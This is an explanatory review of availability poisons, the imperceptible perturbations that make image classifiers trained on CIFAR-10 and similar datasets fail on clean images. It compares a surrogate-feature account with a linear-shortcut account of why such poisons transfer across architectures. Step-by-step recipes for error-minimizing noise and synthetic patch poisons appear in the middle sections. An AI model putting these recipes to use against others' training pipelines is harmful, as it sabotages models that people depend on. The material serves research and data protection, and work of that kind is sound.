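# Simple learnable shortcuts as an explanation of why availability poisons transfer across network architectures

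## What availability poisons are and what it means for them to transfer

An availability poison is a set of small changes to the images in a training set. The labels stay correct and the pictures look normal to a person, but a neural network trained on them does badly on ordinary photographs. Researchers usually test these poisons on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes and 10,000 more images for testing. Trained on the original images, ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, labels about 95% of the test images correctly. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, trained the same network on perturbed copies of those images, and it labelled only 6.25% of the test images correctly.

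*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists unlearnable examples, availability attacks, delusive attacks and generalization attacks among the names for such data. Papers also use different names for the people involved. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) calls the person who perturbs the data the defender, because that person is protecting photographs from unwanted use. Fowl and colleagues call the same person the poisoner and call whoever trains on the data the victim.

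*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability poisons from two better-known attacks that are easy to confuse with them, adversarial examples and backdoors. An adversarial example is a perturbed test image that makes a trained model err. A backdoor alters the training data, but the resulting model works normally until a trigger pattern appears in its input. An availability poison also alters the training data, but it lowers the model's accuracy on clean images.

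### The poisoner and the victim

People usually use availability poisons to keep control over data that others might scrape. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites, as the reason for the field, a private company that gathered more than three billion face images without permission to build commercial face recognition. A person might perturb a selfie before posting it. A social media company might perturb every photograph its users upload, so that scraped copies are useless to a competitor while the company keeps the originals. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that remedies from courts and regulators come after the misuse, whereas the owner of an image can act only before releasing it.

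The poisoner sees the images and labels and may train any network on them while designing the perturbations, but does not know the victim's architecture, random starting weights or training routine. After release, the poisoner can change nothing, while the victim can compress the images, filter them or pick a different network. Zhang and colleagues treat this blind setting as the demanding test of any protective method, since owners can rarely inspect the service that will process their pictures. A poison that worked only on the poisoner's own network would therefore give owners little protection.

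*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, by Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, considers it unlikely that anyone will use these poisons in practice, partly because the poisoner must perturb more than half of the training set. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, for example, a ResNet-18 trained only on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 84.3% accuracy. Adding the other four fifths in poisoned form raised this to 86.9%, so the poisoned images taught the network little but did not lower its accuracy. Most experiments on why poisons work avoid this problem by perturbing every training image.

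### The two-level objective

Fowl and colleagues state the poisoner's problem as one optimization nested inside another:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta),\,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation the poisoner adds to the image. $F$ is the network's architecture and $\theta$ its weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as a prediction gets worse, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that clean images come from. In the lower line, the victim finds the weights that best fit the perturbed images. In the upper line, the poisoner picks perturbations so that those weights give the largest possible loss on clean images.

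Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network, because improving the perturbations by even one step would require differentiating through the victim's entire training run. Poisoners approximate the solution instead, most often by training a surrogate network to stand in for the victim's. Error-minimizing noise makes a surrogate's training loss very small, error-maximizing noise makes a trained surrogate misclassify the image, and a few methods use no network at all. The formula also contains only one $F$. A poisoner who uses ResNet-18 as $F$ is at best solving the problem for ResNet-18, and the formula can't be used to predict what will happen to a victim with a different architecture.

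The set $\Delta$ is the perturbation budget, which limits how much the poisoner may change an image. The most common budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. Huang and colleagues take a change of this size to be invisible to people. Other papers limit the total length of the perturbation, its L2 norm, and let the poisoner distribute it freely over the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so changing every one by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1, which several experiments use, is therefore tighter overall, though it allows larger changes to single pixels. Accuracies from papers with different budgets are not directly comparable.

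### One perturbation per class or one per image

A class-wise poison adds the same perturbation to every image in a class, while a sample-wise poison gives each image its own. With plain random noise, this choice can greatly affect how well the poison works.

Fowl and colleagues added fresh random noise to each CIFAR-10 image within the 8/255 budget, and a ResNet-18 still reached 90.5% on clean test images. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy falls to about 10% when the poisoner instead draws one random pattern per class and adds it to every image of that class. The budget is the same in both cases, so the size of the change cannot explain the gap. The two cases differ in how the noise relates to the label. With class-wise noise, the same faint pattern is on all 5,000 dog images and no others, so a network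 can reduce its training loss by detecting the pattern and ignoring the dog. This rule fails on clean test images because they lack the pattern. Noise drawn independently for each image is unrelated to the label, so it gives the network no such rule to learn.

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with class-wise random noise and found that its performance collapsed mainly after the fifteenth epoch, or pass through the data. A victim who stopped there could still get a useful model. Victims can also defeat class-wise poisons by averaging all the images of a class, which exposes the shared pattern, and then subtracting it. For this reason, much of the research concerns sample-wise poisons, which give each image a different perturbation. A poisoner can still build some common structure into the perturbations for a class, such as dogs.

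### Linear separability and shortcuts

Researchers can look for common structure by testing whether a simple classifier can find it. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products to get one score per class, and picks the class with the highest score. Perturbations are linearly separable if such a classifier can sort them by class. To check, researchers subtract each clean image from its poisoned version and fit the classifier to the differences. Yu and colleagues found that the perturbations of several strong poisons were almost perfectly separable. In comparison, a linear classifier that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted to clean CIFAR-10 images got only 54% of those same images right, because recognizing something like a dog from raw pixels takes more than a weighted sum.

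That result connects poisons to the wider study of shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network that appears to recognize cows but fails on a cow at the beach, because grass had predicted the label well enough during training. For a poison, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in clean test data. A poisoner adds this feature deliberately and makes it too faint to see, unlike the grass, which is visible and got into the photographs by accident.

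Which features are easy to learn depends partly on how a network processes an image. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It was fully connected, meaning that each pixel had its own weights. They note in a footnote that a convolutional network could not, by design, have taken this shortcut.

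### Networks that differ in design and in history

Most victim models in the literature are convolutional networks. Their basic component is the filter, a small grid of weights, often three by three. The network slides each filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. ResNet, VGG, DenseNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet arrange their layers differently, but all use local filters whose weights are shared across positions.

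*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which works on larger pieces of the image. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with one learned linear map, and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. Self-attention layers then update each patch's vector using information from all the others, however far apart the patches are. With patches four pixels wide, a CIFAR-10 image becomes a sequence of 64 vectors. Beyond the division into patches, the design builds in little information about which parts of an image are adjacent, so the network has to learn those relations from data.

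Victims can also differ in whether they were pretrained. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the poisoned data. Fine-tuning starts with a network already trained on another large dataset, such as ImageNet. The practitioner replaces its final layer to match the new classes and continues training on the new images. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that practitioners commonly fine-tune because training from scratch needs many labelled images, while research on poisons has concentrated on randomly initialized victims. A fine-tuned victim can have exactly the same architecture as the surrogate but start with features learned without the poison.

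### Measuring transfer

A poison transfers when a network trained on it has low clean test accuracy even though the poisoner used a different architecture. Clean test accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network labels correctly. Huang and colleagues computed sample-wise error-minimizing noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate and trained four networks on the poisoned images. Their clean test accuracy was 19.9% for ResNet-18, 18.9% for ResNet-50, 20.3% for DenseNet-121 and 29.0% for VGG-11, whereas each network exceeded 91% when trained on clean data. The poison was weaker against VGG-11, but the difference is small compared with the drop from above 91%.

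A victim model can fit its poisoned training data almost perfectly and still have low accuracy on clean images. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, the victim models labelled more than 99.9% of the poisoned training images correctly. The problem therefore shows up only when the model is tested on clean images.

With ten equally common classes, a network that guesses at random or always answers "ship" gets 10% accuracy. Accuracy can fall well below 10% only if the network's outputs depend on what the image shows, and to score 0% the network would have to avoid the right answer every time. The 6.25% that Fowl and colleagues reported is too low to be chance, because if predictions were unrelated to the images, accuracy on 10,000 test images would typically differ from 10% by only about 0.3 points. They traced the shortfall to systematic misclassification. When the poisoner had perturbed dog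 images so that the surrogate classified them as cats, the victim learned to associate cat features with the label "dog" and later classified clean cats as dogs. A score near 10% is harder to interpret, because it can come from guessing or from a mixture of right answers and consistent errors.

Some poisons hardly transfer at all. In a 2022 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested class-wise random noise on six convolutional networks and a vision transformer, under an L2 budget of 1. Clean test accuracy was 18% for ResNet-18 and 10% for DenseNet, but 82% for VGG-19, 87% for EfficientNet and 74% for the vision transformer. Perturbations that they computed on a ResNet-18, whether to minimize or to maximize error, kept all six convolutional networks at or below about 32% under the same budget, though the vision transformer reached roughly 41%. A pattern that perfectly predicts the label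 can therefore ruin one network and leave another almost unharmed. An explanation of transfer has to identify which other property of a perturbation keeps it effective when the architecture changes.

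## The surrogate account: networks trained on the same data share gradients and features

Most poisoners adjust the images until a surrogate network responds as they want. Two networks trained on the same images may come to depend on much the same details, even if their layers differ. If they do, a change that affects one will also affect the other, which is how the surrogate account explains transfer. This would also help to explain why class-wise random noise, which nobody had fitted to any network, ruined some networks and spared others.

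### How error-minimizing noise works

Huang and colleagues replaced the poisoner's original goal, a high loss on clean images, with one that is much easier to compute:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner minimization adjusts each image's perturbation and the outer one adjusts the surrogate's weights. Both reduce the loss on the correct label, and the loss on clean images appears nowhere. The reasoning was that a network learns from its errors, so an image that produces almost no loss will hardly change the weights. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure has three steps:

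1. Take a ResNet-18 with random starting weights and update the weights on ten small batches of perturbed images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and go through the whole training set. For each image, compute how the loss depends on every pixel value, and move each value by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. Do this 20 times, cutting back any change that exceeds 8/255.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed training set. If it is still 1% or more, go back to the first step with the same network. Otherwise stop and release the images.

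The second step uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. Attackers normally use PGD to raise a network's loss, but here it lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues note that the surrogate must take few weight updates between rounds for the noise to work. This is probably because a surrogate trained for longer would fit the photographs themselves, leaving little loss for the perturbations to remove. The process takes about 60% as long as training a network normally. The class-wise version builds up one perturbation per class from a fifth of the training images and stops once the error falls below 10%.

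Huang and colleagues used ResNet-18 as the surrogate throughout and tested the noise on four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for which they doubled the budget to 16/255. The table gives clean test accuracy, in percent, after training on sample-wise noise.

| Victim | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
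|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 35.91 | 29.00 | 17.71 | 11.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.22 | 19.93 | 14.81 | 12.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.66 | 18.89 | 12.19 | 11.12 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.25 | 20.25 | 13.71 | 15.44 |

With clean training data, the same networks scored above 95% on SVHN, above 91% on CIFAR-10, 68–74% on CIFAR-100 and 49–64% on the ImageNet subset. Class-wise noise was stronger in most cases and left all four networks between 13% and 17% on CIFAR-10. VGG-11 was the least affected on three of the four datasets, which fits the idea that it shares less with the ResNet-18 surrogate. But ResNet-50 did slightly worse than ResNet-18 on every dataset, so sharing the surrogate's exact architecture did not make a victim more vulnerable.

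The noise also carried over between datasets. Huang and colleagues computed class-wise noise on ImageNet and added it to the most similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as zebra noise to horses and container-ship noise to ships. Three networks trained on the result reached only about 10% accuracy. This is weak evidence that networks use overlapping features for zebras and horses, because each CIFAR-10 class received its own constant pattern, and a constant random pattern can also reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 10%.

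### How error-maximizing noise works

Fowl and colleagues trained their surrogate in the ordinary way, on clean images for 40 epochs, and then left its weights $\theta^*$ alone. They perturbed the training images with one of two objectives:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\delta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

$$\text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\delta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big)$$

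The untargeted version pushes each image away from its true class without specifying another. The targeted version pushes all images of a class towards the same wrong class, $g(y)$. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues chose the class three places further along the label list, so airplanes moved towards cats and cats towards frogs. Both versions take 250 PGD steps, with random image augmentation inside the loop. The poisoner then releases the images with their correct labels.

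Huang and colleagues had already tried sample-wise error-maximizing noise, using 20 PGD steps, and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning. The number of steps probably explains part of the disagreement. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 victim scored 76.35% after a one-step attack, 16.53% after 50 steps, 9.87% after 100 and 6.25% after 250.

The next table gives clean test accuracy, in percent, for their poisons on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the surrogate was adversarially trained. Adversarial training applies new perturbations throughout training to make the images as hard as possible to classify, so the network has to become insensitive to small changes.

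| Surrogate and poison | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 92.24 | 94.56 | 94.68 | 94.90 | 92.31 |
| ResNet-18, untargeted, 4/255 | 52.97 | 40.14 | 41.06 | 42.91 | 33.99 |
| ResNet-18, targeted, 4/255 | 28.49 | 23.79 | 23.05 | 20.90 | 20.53 |
| ResNet-18, untargeted, 8/255 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-18, targeted, 8/255 | 7.03 | 7.25 | 7.08 | 6.22 | 7.15 |
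| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 |
| VGG-19, 8/255 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 |
| MobileNetV2, 8/255 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 |
| Small convolutional network, 8/255 | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 85.58 | 81.79 | 80.99 | 80.39 | 77.70 |

Every ordinary surrogate produced a poison that worked on all five victims. ResNet-18 was the best surrogate for every victim, even those with a different architecture, so a matching architecture is not the main thing that makes a surrogate good. For example, a VGG-19 victim scored 20.88% on a poison made with another VGG-19 and only 10.98% on one made with a ResNet-18.

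The choice of objective mattered more on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 victim reached 66.56% accuracy when trained on clean data, 36.63% with the untargeted poison and 1.45% with the targeted one. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images into a few classes, so the perturbations carry little information about the label and the victim doesn't learn to rely on them. If that is right, an effective perturbation has to help predict the label as well as fool the surrogate.

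### Shared gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out when a perturbation made for one model should affect another. Suppose an attacker may change an image by at most $\epsilon$ in L2 length, and the loss is close to linear over that short distance. The best change for the surrogate then points along the surrogate's gradient, the direction in pixel space in which its loss rises fastest. Adding that change raises the victim's loss by about

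$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2\,\cos\varphi$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the victim's own gradient and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the surrogate is as good as the victim itself. If they are at right angles, the perturbation does nothing to the victim. With the sign reversed, the same formula covers error-minimizing noise, which lowers the victim's loss by as much as the gradients agree.

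For poisoning, the relevant gradient describes how a change to a training image affects the loss on clean images after training. Demontis and colleagues computed it only for simple classifiers, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, because they considered the problem unsolved for neural networks. In a task that separated handwritten eights from nines, poisons transferred better when the surrogate's and victim's gradients were better aligned. The gradients were usually better aligned when the two models had similar complexity, meaning similar freedom to fit their training data. But these attacks added a limited number of poisoned images to a clean training set, and the experiments used neural networks only as victims. Those networks were fairly resistant to poisons made with the simplest linear surrogates. The formula gives a reason to expect transfer, but the experiments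 don't show that it explains transfer between deep networks.

In *Self-Ensemble Protection*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) measured the angle between the gradients of deep networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using ResNet-18, SENet-18 (a related design), VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. The gradients were close to orthogonal, which counts against the claim that networks share gradients in a strong sense. A weaker claim could still hold, because an attack usually affects the surrogate far more than is needed to change its prediction, and a small fraction of that effect might be enough to change the victim's. Even so, the case for shared features is stronger than the case for shared gradients.

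### Shared non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they distinguish

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \quad\text{(useful)}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 \quad\text{(robustly useful)}$$

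A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary makes the worst small change to the image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary photographs, but a small change can reverse its correlation with the label. Normal training rewards a network for using anything that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for a person to notice. Because non-robust features are properties of the data, separately trained networks will probably learn many of the same ones, so an adversarial example that alters them to fool one network should fool the others.

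To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network would assign it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the perturbations were the new network's only substantial source of correct information, yet it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

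In a harder version, they moved every label to the next class on the list, so that all the dogs were labeled "frog". The visible shapes still predict the training labels well, but a network that uses them will call clean dogs frogs. The new network still got 43.7% of clean images right, so it must have relied heavily on the features hidden in the perturbations, such as the frog features in the dog images. When an adversarially trained network made the perturbations instead, accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the new network gave 65.5% of clean images the shifted label because it had learned from the shapes.

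Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on a shifted dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that reached the highest clean test accuracy were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures are a small sample, but this pattern is what one would expect if transfer depended on shared features. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn a good classifier. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful features, although the ones that transfer seem to.

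### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Ilyas and colleagues would label a dog image perturbed towards "cat" as "cat". Fowl and colleagues' poison uses the same kind of image but keeps the label "dog", so the victim later calls clean cats dogs. In the targeted version, where images labelled $y$ carry the features of class $g(y)$, a victim that used only these features would assign a clean image of class $c$ to class $g^{-1}(c)$, which is never $c$, and would therefore score 0%.

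Real victims score somewhat higher, since they also learn other things or partly guess. Suppose a victim gives a systematically wrong answer on a fraction $p$ of clean test images and guesses among the ten classes on the rest. Its accuracy is $(1-p)/10$, so a score of 6.25% requires $p=0.375$. If the victim does better than guessing on the remaining images, $p$ must be larger.

Fowl and colleagues confirmed that victims confuse the same pairs of classes as the surrogate. They also tested the explanation by giving the untargeted poison images the labels that the surrogate assigned to them. This raised a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy from 6.25% to 78.98%, and the other four architectures reached between 74% and 79%. The new labels probably don't just pass on the surrogate's decision rule regardless of what the images contain, because when Fowl and colleagues had the surrogate label house-number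 images from SVHN, a network trained on those scored only about 30% on CIFAR-10.

In another test, they relabelled the targeted poison in the same way and removed every photograph of a cat. A network trained on the remaining images could still recognize clean cats. Given the shift of three places, it must have learned cat features from perturbed airplanes. This is probably the best evidence that the perturbations contain real features of the wrong class and that a newly trained network learns them.

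Chen and colleagues found the same pairwise confusions with a stronger poison of the same type, which left a ResNet-18 with 4.73% accuracy. They made the perturbed images with a ResNet-18, but DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 networks misclassified most of them during training, so the features transferred across architectures. In another experiment, they poisoned only five of the ten classes and gave each the features of one of the five clean classes, so that ships, for example, carried cat features. The victim had to separate clean cats labelled "cat" from ships with cat features labelled "ship". It classified clean test images from the five clean classes well but assigned all those from the poisoned classes to clean classes. It seems to have used perturbations to identify poisoned classes, which goes beyond a simple swap of features.

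Whether the victim scores below chance also depends on how the poisoner makes the noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, regenerated both kinds of poison within the 8/255 budget and trained ResNet-18 victims on them. The victim's accuracy was 22.51%, well above chance, with the targeted error-maximizing poison and 13.20% with the error-minimizing poison. The higher score does not refute the feature explanation, because a weaker poison leaves the victim more correct information to use. But it means that low scores are not a reliable sign of targeted error-maximizing poison.

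The argument from wrong-class features doesn't cover error-minimizing noise, which pushes each image towards its own label and is made with a surrogate that never trains on clean images. To explain why this noise transfers, we have to assume that different networks learn similar things from perturbed images early in training, which neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Fowl and colleagues tested. The two poisons also respond differently when the victim uses adversarial training. Fu and colleagues found that training against changes of 1/255 restored accuracy to 92.16% on the error-maximizing poison, but only to 22.08% on the error-minimizing one. Accuracy on the error-minimizing poison rose to 71.43% at 2/255 and 87.71% at 3/255. Fragile features are a good explanation of the error-maximizing poison but a less convincing one of the error-minimizing poison.

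### What should happen if the account is right

The surrogate account and the shortcut account overlap, because cat features in pictures of dogs are shortcuts. The accounts differ on why networks with different architectures all learn these shortcuts. According to the surrogate account, they do so because they share features of natural images, and the poisoner needs a trained network to find those features. Yu and colleagues think the simplicity of the perturbations is enough to explain this.

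If the surrogate account is right, poisons should work better when the surrogate resembles the victim more closely, and when they are made with methods that help ordinary adversarial examples transfer. Chen and colleagues' results support the second prediction. They used a very tight perturbation budget of 2/255, which leaves more room for differences between methods. With Fowl and colleagues' method and one ResNet-18 surrogate, victims with five different architectures reached between 40.5% and 52.2% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then computed perturbations from the combined gradients of 30 networks, six of each architecture. Attackers had long used such ensembles to make adversarial examples transfer, and here the ensemble lowered the victims' accuracy to between 16.3% and 29.2%.

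Resemblance to the victim mattered much less. Chen and colleagues also combined 30 checkpoints (saved copies) from the training of a single ResNet-18. The victims scored between 17.8% and 28.1%, almost the same as with the ensemble that included their own architectures. Together with Fowl and colleagues' results for different surrogates, this suggests that a poisoner should look for perturbations that work on many networks at once and need not guess the victim's design. Shared features could explain this, but so could averaging over many networks, if it removes the complicated parts of a perturbation and leaves a simple pattern.

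The account also implies that a victim with different features should be harder to poison. This could apply to a vision transformer or to a network pretrained on another dataset. The clearest prediction is that perturbations made without training any network should not transfer reliably to architectures their maker has never tried, because they cannot exploit learned features of natural images. Poisons based on neural tangent kernels cannot test this prediction, because these kernels approximate the training of very wide networks and so act as surrogates themselves.

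## The shortcut account: the perturbation is a simple pattern that predicts the label

Yu and colleagues made effective poisons without training a network, by adding random patterns of blocks to the images. This would be unlikely to work if poisons transferred only because networks learn the same features from photographs. The researchers argue that strong poisons contain patterns simple enough for a linear classifier to sort by label, and that deep networks rely on such patterns even when they are very faint. On this view, a surrogate network is just one way to find a simple pattern, and it doesn't need to resemble the victim network.

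### Fitting linear classifiers to the perturbations

Yu and colleagues first examined CIFAR-10 perturbations from four existing methods: error-minimizing noise, error-maximizing noise, DeepConfuse and NTGA. DeepConfuse trains a second network to produce the perturbations while a surrogate trains on them. NTGA uses a neural tangent kernel to approximate how the victim will train. They flattened each perturbation into a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled it to length one and gave it the label of its image. Then they trained a linear classifier and a small two-layer network to predict the label from the perturbation alone.

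Yu and colleagues also checked whether the surrogates' activation function explained the results. The surrogates used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore exactly linear within each of many small regions of pixel space, which might make perturbations computed from its gradients simple too. To test this, they replaced ReLU with Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, for two of the methods and made the perturbations again. The table gives training accuracy in percent.

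| Data | Linear, ReLU surrogate | Linear, Tanh surrogate | Two-layer, ReLU surrogate | Two-layer, Tanh surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Error-maximizing, untargeted | 91.5 | 92.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Error-minimizing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NTGA | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| DeepConfuse | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Clean images (no surrogate) | 49.9 | – | 70.1 | – |

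A linear classifier can memorize little of this data. With 3,072 inputs, it can typically split only about 6,000 unstructured points into two arbitrary groups, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Its high training accuracy therefore means that the perturbations within each class must share some structure. Replacing ReLU with Tanh made almost no difference, so ReLU is not the source of that structure. The untargeted error-maximizing noise was the least separable, which fits Fowl and colleagues' suggestion that it contains less information about the label. On CIFAR-10, however, it was about as strong a poison as the targeted version.

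Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test on more poisons and found almost perfect separability for all except the autoregressive perturbations. They also fitted linear classifiers to the poisoned images, since a victim has no access to the perturbations alone. The classifier reached 100% on images with error-minimizing noise, but only 62.4% on those with targeted error-maximizing noise and 31.5% on those with NTGA, compared with 53.9% on clean images. A poison can therefore be strong even when a linear classifier can't find its pattern in the poisoned images. For these poisons, the shortcut account holds only if a deep network is better at isolating the pattern from the photograph. This is plausible for a convolutional network, because a filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels from each other removes much of a photograph's smooth content.

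### Making a pattern without a network

The strong poisons might be separable only as a side effect of whatever makes them work. To find out whether separability was enough by itself, Yu and colleagues generated synthetic separable perturbations. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, with patches eight pixels wide, the procedure is:

1. Work with lists of 25 numbers, one for each patch in a five-by-five grid. Each list is a point in a 25-dimensional space. Place a hypercube there and assign each class its own corner. There are about 33 million corners, so ten classes use very few of them.
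2. For each image in a class, draw 25 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Multiply these numbers by a random 25-by-25 matrix that is the same for the whole class. This makes the numbers vary together in a way specific to the class.
4. Add the coordinates of the class's corner. The images of a class now form a cloud of points around that corner.
5. Turn each of the 25 numbers into a flat patch of eight by eight identical pixels. Put the patches together into a 40-by-40 picture and crop it to 32 by 32.
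6. Scale the picture down to the perturbation budget and add it to a photograph of the same class.

*What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022), an earlier, anonymous version of the paper, specifies that the matrix entries lie between −1 and 1. With entries of that size, the third step raises the standard deviation of each number from 1 to about 2.9, so the hypercube needs long sides to keep the clouds apart. If the sides are long enough, a flat boundary can separate any two classes. Copying the numbers into patches doesn't change this, because a linear classifier could use only one pixel from each patch.

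The budget is an L2 length of $\sqrt{d}\cdot 6/255$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 this is about 1.30, which is less than the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. The procedure uses only the labels and the image size, not the images themselves. Without a graphics processor, it took under three seconds on each dataset that Yu and colleagues timed. On the same server, generating error-minimizing noise took about an hour for CIFAR-10 and more than seven hours for the ImageNet subset.

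Every image gets a different perturbation, but all the perturbations within a class are variations on one pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images with these perturbations, and its weights closely matched the original blocks. They then removed the directions given by those weights from every training image. This raised a ResNet-18 victim's clean test accuracy from 25.8% to 88.0%, so the block pattern caused most of the damage.

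### Why the patches are necessary

Yu and colleagues tried a simpler method on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, skipping the patches and drawing all the pixel values directly from the clouds. The victims still reached high accuracy on clean images. They were trained with random crops and flips, two standard forms of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images each time the network sees them.

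Crops and flips move pixel values to new positions. The usual CIFAR-10 crop shifts the picture by up to four pixels along each axis, which gives 81 positions, and the flip doubles this to 162 versions. If neighbouring values are unrelated, even a one-pixel shift produces a pattern that has almost nothing in common with the original. The victim would then have to learn 162 nearly unrelated patterns per class instead of one.

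With eight-pixel patches, a one-pixel sideways shift leaves seven columns in every eight unchanged. Ignoring the edges of the picture, about half of the pixels keep their original value on average over all 81 positions. The flip adds a mirror image, which also consists of large blocks. Patches probably also suit convolutional filters, which combine neighbouring pixels and so reinforce matching values. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the patches give the perturbation local correlation, as in natural images. Their procedure uses no trained network, but the choice of patches draws on knowledge of how images look and how people train on them.

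Patches also withstand stronger augmentation better than error-minimizing noise does. Yu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and with CutMix and Mixup, which combine two images into one. With patches, clean test accuracy was 10.6% under Cutout, 17.7% under CutMix and 39.5% under Mixup, compared with 18.9%, 32.3% and 57.4% with error-minimizing noise. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, weakens flat patches less than it weakens most other perturbations. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, compressing the images to JPEG quality 50 out of 100 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy to 34.7% with the synthetic patches, 55.1% with error-minimizing noise and 78.7% with targeted error-maximizing noise.

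### How well the synthetic perturbations transfer

The next table gives clean test accuracy, in percent, for networks that Yu and colleagues trained on the synthetic perturbations.

| Victim | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 18.1 | 28.3 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.7 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 14.7 |

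With clean training data, the same networks scored above 95% on SVHN, above 91% on CIFAR-10, 67–77% on CIFAR-100 and 79–83% on the ImageNet subset. The last two datasets have 100 classes, so guessing would give 1% accuracy. The victims must therefore have learned something useful from the photographs.

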